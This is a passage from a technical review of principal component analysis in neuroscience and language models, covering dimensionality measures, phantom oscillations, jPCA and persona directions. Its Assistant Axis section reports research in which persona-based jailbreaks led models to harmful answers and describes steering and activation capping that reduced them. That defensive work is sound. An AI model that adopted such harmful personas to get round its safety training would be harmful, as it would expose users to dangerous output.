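| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

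Special tokens are markers that the software adds, such as the one that opens a text. Without that marker, dropping the first token no longer helps in Llama-3.1-8B, where PC1 still accounts for 91% of the variance. Passage length also matters because outlier tokens make up a smaller share of longer passages. In Pythia-160M, PC1 accounted for 88% of the variance with 128-token passages and 33% with 2,049-token passages.

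A more general filter drops tokens whose activity vectors are unusually long. In Qwen3-8B, excluding vectors more than five times the median length removed only 0.8% of the tokens and cut PC1's share of the variance at layer 7 from 99.7% to 2.9%. But at layer 30, a cutoff of twenty times the median removed nothing, and PC1 still accounted for 75% of the variance. Anyone filtering by length therefore has to check the cutoff at each layer.

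Other remedies keep every token. The analyst can remove the PC1 part of each centred vector, replacing x with x − (d₁·x)d₁, or divide each vector by its length. Whitening divides every component by its standard deviation. This magnifies directions that hardly vary, so Delisle and Tan first add a small constant to each eigenvalue. They also restore the PC1 part before passing activity back to the language model, because the model's attention sinks depend on it. In vision models, changing the architecture can prevent the problem. PC1 accounted for 96.2% of the variance across image patches in the model DINOv2, but 4% in a version with registers, which are extra tokens where the model can store intermediate results.

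Massive activations have less effect on analyses of condition averages and differences. If a massive activation contributes the same vector to every condition, PCA removes it by subtracting the mean. Taking the difference between two prompts that share it also removes it.

### Trajectories through the layers

Another way to limit the effect of the first token is to record only the last one. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) did this in *Transformer Dynamics*, where they treated activity as a path, as neuroscientists do, but followed it through depth instead of time. They recorded the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B just before each attention module and each perceptron, which gave 64 vectors of 4,096 coordinates for every passage. They then ran a single PCA over all passages and all 64 stages to get a common set of axes.

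The 1,000 passages followed similar curved paths when plotted on the first two components. Early stages spread their variance over many components, while later stages needed fewer to explain the same share. Pooling all the stages in one PCA may account for some of this difference. Activity vectors grow longer with depth, so the later stages contribute more to the pooled variance and the shared axes fit them better. In the Pythia results, which use a separate PCA for each layer and include all tokens, variance is instead concentrated in fewer components in the middle layers and spreads out again at the end.

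The paths are also smooth, because each module adds its output to the vector it receives. For most coordinates, the correlation between values at successive stages was above 0.8 from the start and generally rose with depth. Smooth paths can look curved in a PCA plot regardless of what the network is computing.

A perturbation test provides stronger evidence of structure. Fernando and Guitchounts replaced the residual-stream vector for one prompt with points from a grid on the plane of the first two principal components, then ran the remaining layers. After replacements at layers 7, 15 and 23, the activations tended to return towards their undisturbed path. After replacements at layer 0 they often ended far from it, and at layer 31, with almost no layers left to correct the change, they deviated even more. The abstract describes this attractor-like behaviour as occurring in the lower layers,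 but the results support it best in the middle layers. The intervention was also severe because it set every direction outside the plane to its average, and Fernando and Guitchounts acknowledge that a model might respond differently to subtler changes.

### The Assistant Axis

The most detailed use of condition averages concerns the characters a language model can play. Developers train chat models to answer as a helpful AI assistant, but a prompt can make the same model answer as a pirate or a judge. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied where the default Assistant lies among these characters in the activity spaces of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

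They drew up 275 character archetypes, such as editor, jester and ghost, with the help of another language model. Each archetype had five system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation), and each prompt preceded the same 240 questions, giving 1,200 responses per archetype. A different model classified each response as playing the character fully, playing it while still identifying as an AI, or not playing it. For each archetype, the researchers averaged the middle-layer residual stream over all response tokens, separately for full and partial role-play. They dropped averages based on fewer than ten responses and ran PCA on the remaining few hundred vectors.

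| Model | Vectors | Components needed for 70% of variance | Typical result of steering away from the Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 448 | 4 | Nonhuman characters |
| Qwen 3 32B | 463 | 8 | Humans with invented pasts |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 377 | 19 | Human and nonhuman characters about equally |

PC1 ran from fantastical or romantic characters, such as the bard and the ghost, to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The ordering of archetypes along PC1 correlated above 0.92 between every pair of models. Later components differed more between models. In Qwen and Llama, PC2 ran from collective beings such as a swarm to individuals such as a teenager, but in Gemma it ran from informal to systematic characters.

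Lu and colleagues then projected the model's default responses onto these axes. On a scale from 0 to 1 between the most extreme archetypes, the default lay 0.03 from one end of PC1 but at least 0.27 from either end of each of the next nine components. This is the main reason for interpreting PC1 as similarity to the Assistant. But the persona components accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variance in raw activity on ordinary chat responses, so an axis that explains much of the variation in averaged activity can explain only a modest share of the variation from token to token.

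The axis may predate the Assistant training. In Gemma without that training, the same analysis gave a PC1 with a cosine similarity of 0.93 to the trained model's PC1. But both versions processed the same responses, which the trained model had written, so some of the agreement may come from the shared text.

#### Comparison with a difference of means

The researchers also computed a direction without PCA, which they named the Assistant Axis, by subtracting the mean of the full role-play vectors from the mean default activity. Its cosine similarity with PC1 exceeded 0.71 at the middle layer of each model and 0.60 at every layer. A cosine of 0.71 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. The two directions are therefore far closer than random directions in thousands of dimensions would be, but they can still differ noticeably.

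Lu and colleagues describe PC1 and the difference of means as equally effective for interventions in their main text, but their appendix shows a difference. Steering along either had similar effects, while limiting activity along PC1 reduced harmful answers less than limiting it along the difference of means. In an older model, Llama 3.1 70B, PC1 did not clearly separate Assistant-like characters from the rest. Lu and colleagues recommend the difference of means because it uses the distinction between default and role-play directly, whereas PC1 captures that distinction only if it produces the most variance.

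#### Steering

To test whether the axis affects behaviour, the researchers added multiples of it to the residual stream at every token. They prompted the models to play 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, and asked questions like "Who are you?" Steering away from the Assistant made all three models more likely to answer as someone else. For example, Qwen, prompted to act as an economist, said it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose.

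Steering models towards the Assistant made them less susceptible to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass safety training. Across 1,100 combinations of a harmful persona and a question, the unsteered models gave harmful answers in 65% to 89% of cases. Steering reduced these rates significantly, mostly because the models gave harmless advice instead and less often because they refused.

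Constant steering changes every response, so Lu and colleagues also tried a conditional version called activation capping. With v as the axis scaled to length one and τ as a threshold, it replaces each vector h with

h − v · min(v·h − τ, 0).

The formula raises the projection v·h to τ if it is below τ and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Capping activations in eight layers of Qwen or sixteen of Llama cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four capability tests. The researchers chose the layers and threshold using these same measures, so the result may be somewhat inflated.

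### How the choice of archetypes shapes the components

PCA on condition averages describes variation among the conditions the researcher chose. In *The Granularity Axis*, Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026) kept the 240 questions but used 75 roles at five social scales, from individuals such as a worried parent to national and global actors such as the president of the World Bank. In Qwen 3 32B, one of the models in the Assistant study, PC1 explained 46% of the variance and tracked social scale. Its cosine similarity with the difference between large-scale and small-scale roles was 0.98. The default Assistant, which had been at the edge of PC1 in the earlier study, was closest to the middle of the five levels.

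In two smaller models, the scale direction had cosine similarities of only 0.23 and 0.35 with the Assistant Axis, and removing the Assistant Axis left the ordering of the roles intact. The models therefore represent both distinctions, and the list of roles determines which one is the first principal component. The choice of stimuli determined the principal axes of the light-and-tone neurons in the same way.

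A direction whose rank depends on the list can still affect behaviour. When Qin and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B towards the large-scale end on prompts that allowed a local answer, the average rating of its responses rose from 2.00 to 3.17 on a five-point scale of social scope. Qwen3-8B's average rose less, from 2.17 to 2.67. Steering along random directions or the Assistant Axis did not reproduce these shifts.

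The top components also differ between lists of personality traits. Lu and colleagues used 240 traits and found a PC1 that ran roughly from conscientious to impulsive. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) used 385 trait vectors and found intellectual refinement on PC1 (37% of the variance) and interpersonal warmth on PC2 (22%). The two studies also used different extraction methods, so the choice of traits may not fully explain the difference.

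The Assistant study's table favoured its main finding in one respect. An archetype could contribute one vector for full role-play and another for responses that still identified as an AI, so the rows differed by design in their distance from the Assistant. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their list of archetypes is probably incomplete and that the models may have dimensions of character it does not capture.

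## Measuring how many dimensions activity occupies

The Assistant study counted the components needed to explain 70% of the variance among characters. Neuroscientists make similar counts for recorded neurons, and some take a low count as a sign that the underlying circuit has a special organisation. But the count depends on the definition of dimension and on how much the experimenter recorded.

### Three definitions

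The simplest measure is the number of principal components needed to reach a chosen share of the variance. If the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are 4, 3, 2 and 1, the first two components explain 70% of the variance and the first three explain 90%. The count is therefore 2 at a 70% threshold and 3 at an 80% threshold.

The participation ratio needs no threshold. It divides the squared sum of the eigenvalues by the sum of their squares:

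D = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².

For the eigenvalues 4, 3, 2 and 1, the participation ratio is 100/30 ≈ 3.3. Four equal eigenvalues give 4, and a single nonzero eigenvalue gives 1. Because the formula squares the eigenvalues, directions with little variance add little to the ratio. Adding a hundred eigenvalues of 0.01 to the list raises it only to 4.0, although the data now vary in 104 directions.

Both measures are linear: they describe the flat space that contains the data. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to specify a point on the shape the data form, which may be curved. Suppose each neuron's rate varies as cos(θ − φᵢ), where θ is the direction an animal faces and the preferred directions φᵢ are evenly spread. As the animal turns, the activity vector moves around a circle. The intrinsic dimension is 1 because θ alone specifies the vector's position, but the linear dimension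 is 2 because the circle lies in a plane. If the rates instead vary as cos(θ − φᵢ) + ½cos 2(θ − φᵢ), the ring spans four dimensions. The eigenvalues are then in the proportions 1, 1, ¼ and ¼, so the participation ratio is 2.9, while the intrinsic dimension is still 1.

One way to estimate intrinsic dimension is to count the data points within a small distance r of a given point, since this count grows roughly as r raised to the power of the dimension. On a ring, doubling r doubles the count. Noise scatters the points off the ring in every direction, so at distances smaller than the noise the estimate is too high.

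### Why recordings can look low-dimensional

Motor cortex recordings often have few dimensions. Yu and colleagues, for example, needed no more than 12 latents for 61 units. *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings* (Zhao, Pasek and Nemenman, 2026) cites more than a dozen studies, from several brain areas, in which dimensionality was far below the number of recorded neurons. A low number could mean that the circuit confines activity to a few patterns, but an experiment can also produce a low number for other reasons.

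The number of rows is one limit on how many dimensions can be measured. Three activity vectors lie in a plane, however many neurons they describe, and in general the covariance matrix of T vectors has at most T − 1 nonzero eigenvalues once the mean is removed. Activity at successive moments is also similar, so those moments aren't independent samples. Zhao and colleagues note that cortical activity often stays correlated with itself for about 100 milliseconds, while a reach lasts about a second. One reach therefore gives roughly ten independent samples, and even the activity of completely independent neurons would seem to occupy only about ten dimensions.

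A simple task also limits the dimensionality an analyst can measure. If the analyst averages the activity at one moment of a reach separately for each of eight targets, the eight averages span at most seven dimensions. Dimensionality also depends on what the animal is doing. In *Stimuli Reduce the Dimensionality of Cortical Activity* (2016), Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera found that dimensionality in the sensory cortex of alert rats grew linearly with the number of neurons, but significantly faster between trials than during responses to stimuli.

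Noise can raise or lower the estimated dimensionality. Noise that is private to each neuron spreads variance over many directions and raises the participation ratio, while a strong fluctuation common to all neurons adds variance to one direction and lowers the ratio. To measure the dimensions that represent a stimulus, researchers have to separate the repeatable response from both kinds of noise.

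### The power law in mouse visual cortex

The best-known evidence for high dimensionality comes from *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (2019), in which Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues made this separation. They recorded about 10,000 neurons in awake mice while showing about 2,800 natural images twice each. Their method, cross-validated PCA, finds the principal axes of the responses to one presentation of the images, projects the responses to both presentations onto those axes, and averages the product of the two projections. The image-related part remains after averaging because it is the same both times, while noise that is independent between presentations averages to zero.

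The variance along the nth axis fell roughly as 1/n, a power law n^(−α) with α = 1. This spectrum has no point after which the remaining dimensions are negligible. With 10,000 eigenvalues, an exact 1/n law has a participation ratio of only about 58, yet nearly 900 components are needed to explain 75% of the variance. Natural images also have a power-law spectrum, but the neural power law persisted when the researchers removed the images' power law.

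Stringer and colleagues explained the exponent by a conflict between two demands on the code. Spreading variance evenly over many dimensions lets the population carry more information. But the code should also be smooth, so that a small change in the stimulus causes only a small change in activity. The ring shows why smoothness limits how slowly the spectrum can decay:

- The kth pair of components follows cos kθ and sin kθ, so it changes k times as fast as the first pair when the animal turns. Its contribution to the squared speed of the activity vector is k² times its variance.
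- If the variances fall as n^(−α), the total squared speed is proportional to the sum of n^(2−α), which is finite only if α is greater than 3.
- For a stimulus with d independent ways of varying, the number of components with frequency up to k grows as k^d. The nth component therefore has a squared frequency of about n^(2/d), and the condition becomes α > 1 + 2/d.

Natural images vary in so many ways that this bound is close to 1. An exponent of 1 would put mouse visual cortex near the limit, with variance spread over about as many dimensions as a smooth code allows. The researchers also measured larger exponents with simpler sets of stimuli, as the bound predicts.

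Reanalysis of the same recordings has since weakened this account. Pospisil and Pillow (2024), in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, showed that cross-validated PCA is biased. The noise averages out of the variance estimates, but it still tilts the axes along which the method measures variance. In simulations built from the mouse data, the method consistently underestimated the exponent. Their alternative method first estimates the averages of powers of the eigenvalues (the mean, the mean square and so on) using unbiased formulas, then finds the spectrum that fits them best.

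A single power law did not fit the spectrum, because the exponent was about 0.5 for the first ten dimensions, which held about 30% of the variance, and about 1.2 for the rest. A tail exponent of 1.2 is compatible with a smooth code but is not at the limit, so the theory no longer explains the measured value. Compared with an exact 1/n law, the fitted spectrum had a participation ratio 1.68 times as high but needed 357 components instead of 902 to explain 75% of the variance. The preprint therefore described visual cortex as both higher- and lower-dimensional than previously thought, depending on the measure. The published version, *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025), concludes that the representation is substantially lower-dimensional.

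The smoothness argument has a separate theoretical problem. In *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information*, Tatsukawa and Teramae (2025) used Fisher information to prove that a population code does not degrade even when it is highly sensitive to small changes. Fisher information measures how precisely activity determines a stimulus. They instead derive the 1/n law from a trade-off between energy use and coding efficiency. Like the smoothness argument, their derivation explains an exponent that the reanalysis did not find.

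Results from other species are mixed. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* (Kong, Margalit and colleagues, 2022) reports an exponent close to 1 in macaque visual cortex, but the estimate used only 166 neurons and the biased method. *Why all roads don't lead to Rome* (Chorghay, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reports power-law spectra in most of the human visual areas examined, but not in certain higher-order ones.

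### Does dimensionality keep growing with more neurons?

Manley, Lu and colleagues (2024) imaged up to a million neurons across the mouse cortex and found that dimensionality kept growing with the number of neurons recorded. Half of the neural variance lay in sixteen dimensions that correlated with behaviour. The many other dimensions had no immediate relation to behaviour or sensory input.

Dahmen, Recanatesi and colleagues (2026), in *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion with the participation ratio. Their analysis starts from the fact that the ratio depends only on simple statistics of the covariance matrix:

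D = N / [1 + v² + (N − 1)(m² + s²)].

Here N is the number of neurons, v is the standard deviation of their variances, m is the mean covariance between pairs of neurons, and s is the standard deviation of those covariances. The last three are divided by the average variance of a neuron. As N grows, D approaches 1/(m² + s²), so even weak correlations eventually limit it. If v and m are zero and s is 0.05, for example, D is 80 for 100 neurons, 286 for 1,000 and 385 for 10,000, and it never exceeds 400.

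Dahmen and colleagues measured these statistics in 26 electrode recordings of 125 to 520 neurons from mouse visual cortex while the mice saw only a grey screen. The formula predicted that the participation ratio would level off by a few thousand neurons. To check the extrapolation, they imaged about 10,000 neurons in frontal cortex and predicted the ratio for the whole population from random samples of 275. On average, the true value was within one standard deviation of the prediction.

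The two findings are compatible because the measures differ. If sixteen directions hold half of the variance, their shares add up to 1/2, and the squares of those shares add up to at least 16 × (1/32)² = 1/64. The participation ratio therefore cannot exceed 64, even for a million neurons. But a count of all detectable dimensions can keep rising as larger recordings reveal directions with less and less variance.

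### What a randomly connected network would show

To judge whether low dimensionality reflects special wiring, researchers need to know how many dimensions an unspecialised network would have. Zhao and colleagues calculated this for a network with random connections. The input current hᵢ of model neuron i follows

hᵢ + dhᵢ/dt = Σⱼ Jᵢⱼrⱼ + fᵢ,

where the firing rate rⱼ is an S-shaped function of the current hⱼ. The connection strengths Jᵢⱼ are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance g²/N. The constant inputs fᵢ are also random, with standard deviation I, and each set of inputs represents one behavioural context. Without these inputs, activity dies out if g is below 1 and fluctuates chaotically if g is above 1. Strong inputs suppress the chaos, which stops at about I = 4.15 when g = 3.

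Earlier theory gave the participation ratio of such a network only for an infinitely long recording. Zhao and colleagues added a correction for a recording of duration T. If τ is the time over which activity stays correlated with itself, and T is several times longer, their formula is equivalent to

1/D_T ≈ 1/D_∞ + τ/T,

where D_∞ is the participation ratio after unlimited time and D_T is the measured one. If T is ten times τ, a network with a D_∞ of 50 gives a measured value of 8.3, and one with a D_∞ of 1,000 gives 9.9. The short recording almost completely hides a twentyfold difference. Reaching the long-run value would require T/τ to be much larger than the number of neurons.

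Zhao and colleagues compared participation ratios from a random network of 800 model neurons with those Gao and colleagues reported in 2017 for the premotor and motor cortex of monkeys reaching to eight targets. For durations longer than τ, the network's ratios were as low as the measured ones. They did not match at shorter durations, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to details of single neurons that the model leaves out. The match at longer durations also warrants some caution, because the lowest predictions come from inputs strong enough to nearly stop the chaos, where the theory is least reliable.

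Even a perfect match would be weak evidence about the wiring. At these recording durations, the model's possible dimensionalities vary by only about three and are only slightly below those for independent neurons. A network with organised connections could fit just as well. The result therefore removes an argument for special structure, but it is not evidence that motor cortex is wired randomly.

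Zhao and colleagues propose measurements that would be more informative. One is to vary the strength of the input to a brain area, for example by stimulating cells with light. In the model, the long-run dimensionality of the fluctuations first rises by about 50% and then falls, and a rise followed by a fall is easier to detect than an exact number of dimensions. Another is to compare fluctuations between two contexts. If Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the two covariance matrices, their similarity in orientation is

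Tr(Σ₁Σ₂) / √(Tr(Σ₁²) Tr(Σ₂²)),

where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The value is 1 if the fluctuations have the same shape and orientation and 0 if they share no dimensions. In the random network, it drops quickly as inputs get stronger, even when the average responses in the two contexts remain similar. If recorded neurons kept the same orientation under strong inputs, their connections would need more structure than the model has.

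Researchers could also measure how the dimensionality of average responses grows with the number of contexts. The same formula applies, with the number of contexts in place of T/τ. Zhao and colleagues found that published data from prefrontal cortex were close to the formula's prediction, but they had to assume that each block of the task counted as two contexts. The published values were also counts of the components needed to explain 80% of the variance, which can differ considerably from participation ratios.

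### Comparing the whole spectrum

A full eigenvalue spectrum constrains a model more than a single number does. *A critical initialization for biological neural networks* (Pachitariu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared spectra from mice in complete darkness with those of a simpler random network. The network's activity x follows linear dynamics, τ dx/dt = −x + Ax + noise, where τ is now the time constant of a single model unit. The researchers scaled the random connection matrix A so that its largest eigenvalue was almost 1, just short of the point where activity would grow without limit.

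If A is symmetric, meaning that each pair of units has the same connection strength in both directions, the model's exponent can be derived analytically. The covariance matrix is ½(I − A)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix, so an eigenvalue a of A produces a variance of 1/(2(1 − a)). The eigenvalues of a large symmetric random matrix have a semicircular distribution. Near its upper edge, the number of eigenvalues within a distance ε of 1 grows as ε^(3/2). The distance of the nth largest eigenvalue from 1 is therefore roughly proportional to n^(2/3), so the nth largest variance falls as n^(−2/3). For non-symmetric matrices, the researchers found an exponent of about 1.25 numerically.

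| Activity | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Symmetric random network | about 0.67 |
| Non-symmetric random network | about 1.25 |
| Mouse cortex (18 imaging recordings) | 0.7 to 0.85 |
| Many brain areas at once (3 electrode recordings) | 0.7 to 0.85 |
| Hippocampal area CA1 (8 imaging recordings) | 0.4 to 0.5 |

These differences in exponent greatly affect dimensionality. With 10,000 neurons, explaining half the variance takes about 1,500 dimensions if the exponent is 2/3 but only 3 if it is 4/3. The cortical and brain-wide recordings were closest to the symmetric network. They also lacked the rotating patterns that a non-symmetric network produces, and their high-variance components changed more slowly, as the model predicts. In CA1, shuffling each neuron's activity in time barely changed the exponent, which suggests the neurons there shared little activity.

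Estimates of the exponent depend on the method. Earlier work on spontaneous activity had found values of 1 to 1.2, using slower calcium indicators, wider time bins and a different estimator. The new estimator splits the neurons into two halves and calculates covariances between them, which excludes noise private to each neuron, but it doesn't test the result on held-out time points. In the published peer review file, one referee asked whether this might overestimate dimensionality. Pachitariu and colleagues responded with simulations in which the older estimator was strongly biased upward and the new one much less so.

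The referee also questioned the word "initialization", since an adult brain has already learned a great deal. Pachitariu and colleagues replied that the mice had not been trained on tasks requiring persistent activity, and that learning might mainly change a network's inputs and outputs. They kept the title. The spectrum cannot settle this question. It also doesn't identify the connections, because the same 2/3 exponent appeared in simulations with sparse, clustered and mostly local connections. The researchers did find rotating patterns in several recordings of animals performing tasks, so the symmetric model may apply only to spontaneous activity.

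### Dimensions across the layers of artificial networks

Townley and Bonner (2024) note in *Investigating power laws in neural network models of visual cortex* that image networks also have power-law spectra, but their exponents vary. Kong and colleagues found that making image networks more robust to small changes in the input brought their spectra closer to the spectrum of macaque visual cortex. This is consistent with the idea that smooth codes need spectra that decay faster, whether or not the brain operates at the limit.

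In language models, massive activations can make measures of linear dimensionality almost meaningless. If the first component explains a share p of the variance, the participation ratio cannot exceed 1/p². By Delisle and Tan's figures for Pythia-160M, this limit falls from 400 at the input to less than 1.2 after layer 3, then rises to about 280 after the final normalisation. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that activity in the middle layers occupies barely more than one dimension.

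The estimate also depends on which tokens the researcher includes. At layer 7 of Qwen3-8B, removing the few tokens with unusually long activity vectors raises the upper limit from about 1 to almost 1,200.

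## Oscillations and curves that principal components create

Slowly changing activity limits how many dimensions a short recording can reveal and also affects the shape of the principal components. The components of smooth data often look like waves when plotted against time, and often form an arc or a loop when plotted against each other. These shapes can appear even when no neuron or unit oscillates.

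### Why smooth data give wave-shaped components

PCA can use either the covariances between neurons or the dot products between activity patterns at different times. The two matrices have the same nonzero eigenvalues up to a constant factor, and the eigenvectors of the second are the components' time courses. If activity is similar at neighbouring times, the second matrix has a regular pattern.

Take four moments arranged in a loop, so that the last is next to the first. Suppose each has a dot product of 1 with itself, 0.5 with its two neighbours and 0 with the moment opposite:

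[[1, 0.5, 0, 0.5], [0.5, 1, 0.5, 0], [0, 0.5, 1, 0.5], [0.5, 0, 0.5, 1]].

The constant pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) is an eigenvector, but subtracting the mean removes it. The next two eigenvectors, (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), both have an eigenvalue of 1. They are a cosine and a sine, each sampled four times per cycle. The fastest alternation, (1, −1, 1, −1), has an eigenvalue of 0.

Larger loops behave the same way. Whenever the similarity of two moments depends only on the time between them, the eigenvectors are sines and cosines, and if the data are smooth, the slowest waves have the most variance. A real recording has a beginning and an end, which alters the waves somewhat but does not remove them. The argument also applies to space. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) links principal components to waves in physical lattices that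 look the same from every site. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) points out that researchers had found wave-shaped components in smooth images by 1992.

Dyer and Kording were commenting on Shinn's 2023 paper, *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis*, which proved that smoothness and shifts in time or space can each make PCA produce oscillating components from data that do not oscillate. The paper also noted that almost all neuroscience data have one or both properties. Ordinary cross-validation does not detect the problem, because held-out data are as smooth as the data used for fitting and the same waves explain both. Hanson (2024) repeats the warning in the documentation of LearnPCA, a teaching package for the programming language R.

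The waves are also weak evidence about what produced them. Dyer and Kording point out that many different signals share the same slow variation, so unrelated datasets can yield similar components. They also show that three very different sets of points in a plane can have the same principal components, using a single Gaussian cloud, a mixture of several clouds, and a line drawing of a dinosaur.

### One signal with many delays

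Small differences in timing between neurons have a similar effect. In the pooled recordings described earlier, neuron i's activity was approximately aᵢs(t) + aᵢτᵢs′(t). Let a be the vector of strengths aᵢ and b the vector with entries aᵢτᵢ, where τᵢ is the neuron's time shift. In an appendix, Kobak and colleagues show that if a and b are orthogonal, the covariance matrix is approximately

C ≈ aaᵀ⟨s²⟩ + bbᵀ⟨s′²⟩,

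where the angle brackets denote an average over time. The eigenvectors are a and b, and their time courses are the signal and its derivative. The next term of the Taylor expansion adds the second derivative.

For a bell-shaped signal, these derivatives look like waves of rising frequency. The signal itself has only one hump, its first derivative has a hump followed by a trough, and its second derivative has a trough between two humps.

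The effect is larger for briefer signals. Suppose s(t) = exp(−t²/2w²), the recording lasts much longer than w, and the shifts have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ and are unrelated to the strengths. The second component's variance is then about σ²/2w² times that of the first. With σ = 50 milliseconds and w = 100 milliseconds, the ratio is 1/8. Doubling w reduces it to 1/32.

With larger shifts, PCA can produce smooth waves even from a jagged signal. In an online demonstration, Konstantin (2012) generated 50 random levels, repeated each five times to make a vector of 250 values, and made 1,000 copies, each shifted by a random amount. PCA on the copies returned sine waves. Because every shift was equally likely, the covariance between two positions depended only on their separation, as in the four-moment loop.

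Legenkaia (2024), in *Uncertainties in Signal Recovery from Heterogeneous and Convoluted Time Series*, found that smearing signals over time, as calcium indicators do, prevents PCA from recovering them perfectly, even when measurement noise is very weak.

### A random walk looks like a simple curve

An even more striking case involves no signal at all. In a random walk, each position is the previous one plus a random step:

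xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + ξₜ.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what PCA returns when the walk has n steps in a space of far more than n dimensions. The derivation has four steps:

- Random steps in so many dimensions are almost orthogonal. If their average squared length is 1, the dot product of the positions at times s and t is roughly the number of steps they share, which is the smaller of s and t.
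- The inverse of this matrix of dot products has 2 along the diagonal, −1 beside it and 0 elsewhere, except in one corner. Away from the ends, an eigenvector u therefore satisfies −uₜ₋₁ + 2uₜ − uₜ₊₁ = μuₜ.
- The cosine uₜ = cos(θt) solves this equation with μ = 2(1 − cos θ). After subtraction of the mean, the conditions at the two ends allow only θ = πk/n, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, when n is large.
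- The eigenvalue of component k is 1/μ, which is approximately n²/(π²k²). Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, the eigenvalues add up to n²/6, and component k explains a share of 6/(π²k²).

| Component | Shape over the whole walk | Variance explained | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Half a cycle | 60.8% | 60.8% |
| 2 | One cycle | 15.2% | 76.0% |
| 3 | One and a half cycles | 6.8% | 82.7% |
| 4 | Two cycles | 3.8% | 86.5% |

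Twelve components explain 95% of the walk's variance. The participation ratio is only (π²/6)²/(π⁴/90) = 2.5, although the walk moves in a new direction at almost every step. An analyst who didn't know where these numbers came from might conclude that the system was confined to two or three dimensions.

Plotting the components against each other also gives simple curves. Up to scale, the first component is c = cos(πt/n) and the second is cos(2πt/n) = 2c² − 1, so plotting the second against the first gives a parabola. The third is 4c³ − 3c, which gives an S-shaped curve when plotted against the first. Plots of one sinusoid against another are called Lissajous curves. In a simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, the predicted and observed components generally differed by less than the width of the plotted lines.

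The result holds for any distribution of steps with zero mean and finite covariance, provided the steps spread over many more dimensions than there are steps. Adding a constant drift creates a first component along the drift and leaves the others looking like those of a random walk.

Neural activity stays within bounds, so a random walk that is pulled back towards a centre may be a better comparison than a free one. If each step removes a fraction α of the distance from the centre, the walk behaves like a free one for roughly 1/(α(2 − α)) steps, after which its spectrum flattens. In 1,000-step simulations, a walk with α = 0.0001 was almost identical to a free one, while at α = 0.1 the Lissajous curves were unrecognisable. The artefact should therefore be worst in recordings that are not much longer than the time over which activity stays correlated with itself.

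In a free random walk, principal components with more variance also change more slowly, so the same pattern in the recordings of Pachitariu and colleagues is weak evidence for their random network.

### jPCA and the rotations in motor cortex

Oscillating components became the subject of a long dispute about how the brain produces movement. In 2012, Churchland and colleagues published *Neural population dynamics during reaching*, which introduced a method called jPCA. The method first reduces the activity of a population to a few principal components, usually six, and removes the part common to all movements. It then fits the equation

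dz/dt = Mz,

where z holds the components and M is a matrix with Mᵀ = −M. This constraint makes zᵀMz equal to zero, so activity that follows the equation exactly never gets closer to the origin or further from it. In two dimensions, M has the form [[0, −ω], [ω, 0]], and z moves around a circle at ω radians per second. In six dimensions, the fit gives three planes, each with its own speed of rotation.

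Churchland and colleagues applied jPCA to recordings from the motor and premotor cortex of monkeys making reaches. In the leading plane, activity for different reaches rotated in the same direction from different starting points, even though a reach is not a rhythmic movement. They proposed that motor cortex works as a dynamical system, in which preparation sets the starting state and the circuit's own dynamics then generate the activity that drives the muscles. On the older view, the neurons mainly represent quantities such as the direction or speed of the hand.

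Because M can only describe rotations, jPCA returns rotation planes for any dataset, so a plot of the leading plane is not by itself evidence of rotational dynamics. The strength of the evidence depends on how much of the change in activity the fit explains, especially compared with a fit that leaves M unconstrained.

Lebedev and colleagues challenged this interpretation in their 2019 paper *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings of rotation dynamics*, arguing that rotations appear whenever neurons respond in a consistent order. Dyer and Kording summarise the result as showing that jPCA can find rotational dynamics where none exist.

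The time-shift calculation shows how this can happen. Delays between neurons spread the activity over a plane whose coordinates are s and s′. For the bell-shaped signal, s′ = −(t/w²)s, so if the second coordinate is scaled to ws′, the tangent of the activity vector's angle is −t/w. The angle falls steadily from nearly 90 degrees to nearly −90 degrees, which is nearly half a turn. If reaches differ only in response strength, subtracting the average over reaches leaves a positive multiple of this pattern for some reaches and a negative multiple for others. The two groups start on opposite sides of the origin and turn in the same direction. The plot resembles the rotations reported in motor cortex, although each neuron responds only once, with its own delay.

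Elsayed and Cunningham had already tested a different simple explanation in 2017, that the rotations arise because activity is smooth over time and correlated across neurons. *Structure in neuronal population recordings: an expected byproduct of simpler phenomena?* compared recordings from motor cortex with surrogate data, which were random except that they had the same averages and covariances across time, neurons and conditions. The surrogates were therefore as smooth as the recordings and had similarly correlated neurons. jPCA fitted the recordings better, which means they had more dynamical structure than smoothness and correlation alone would produce.

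This answers the objection that the rotations are merely phantom oscillations, but not the objection from Lebedev and colleagues. The surrogates preserve the covariance across time and the covariance across neurons separately, and neither matrix captures the order in which neurons fire. A population with a fixed firing order would therefore pass the test too. Rotation and sequence also partly describe the same activity, since neurons that take part in a rotation peak at different phases. The evidence supports a reproducible order of activity in motor cortex, but it does not show whether the local circuit generates that order or receives it from elsewhere.

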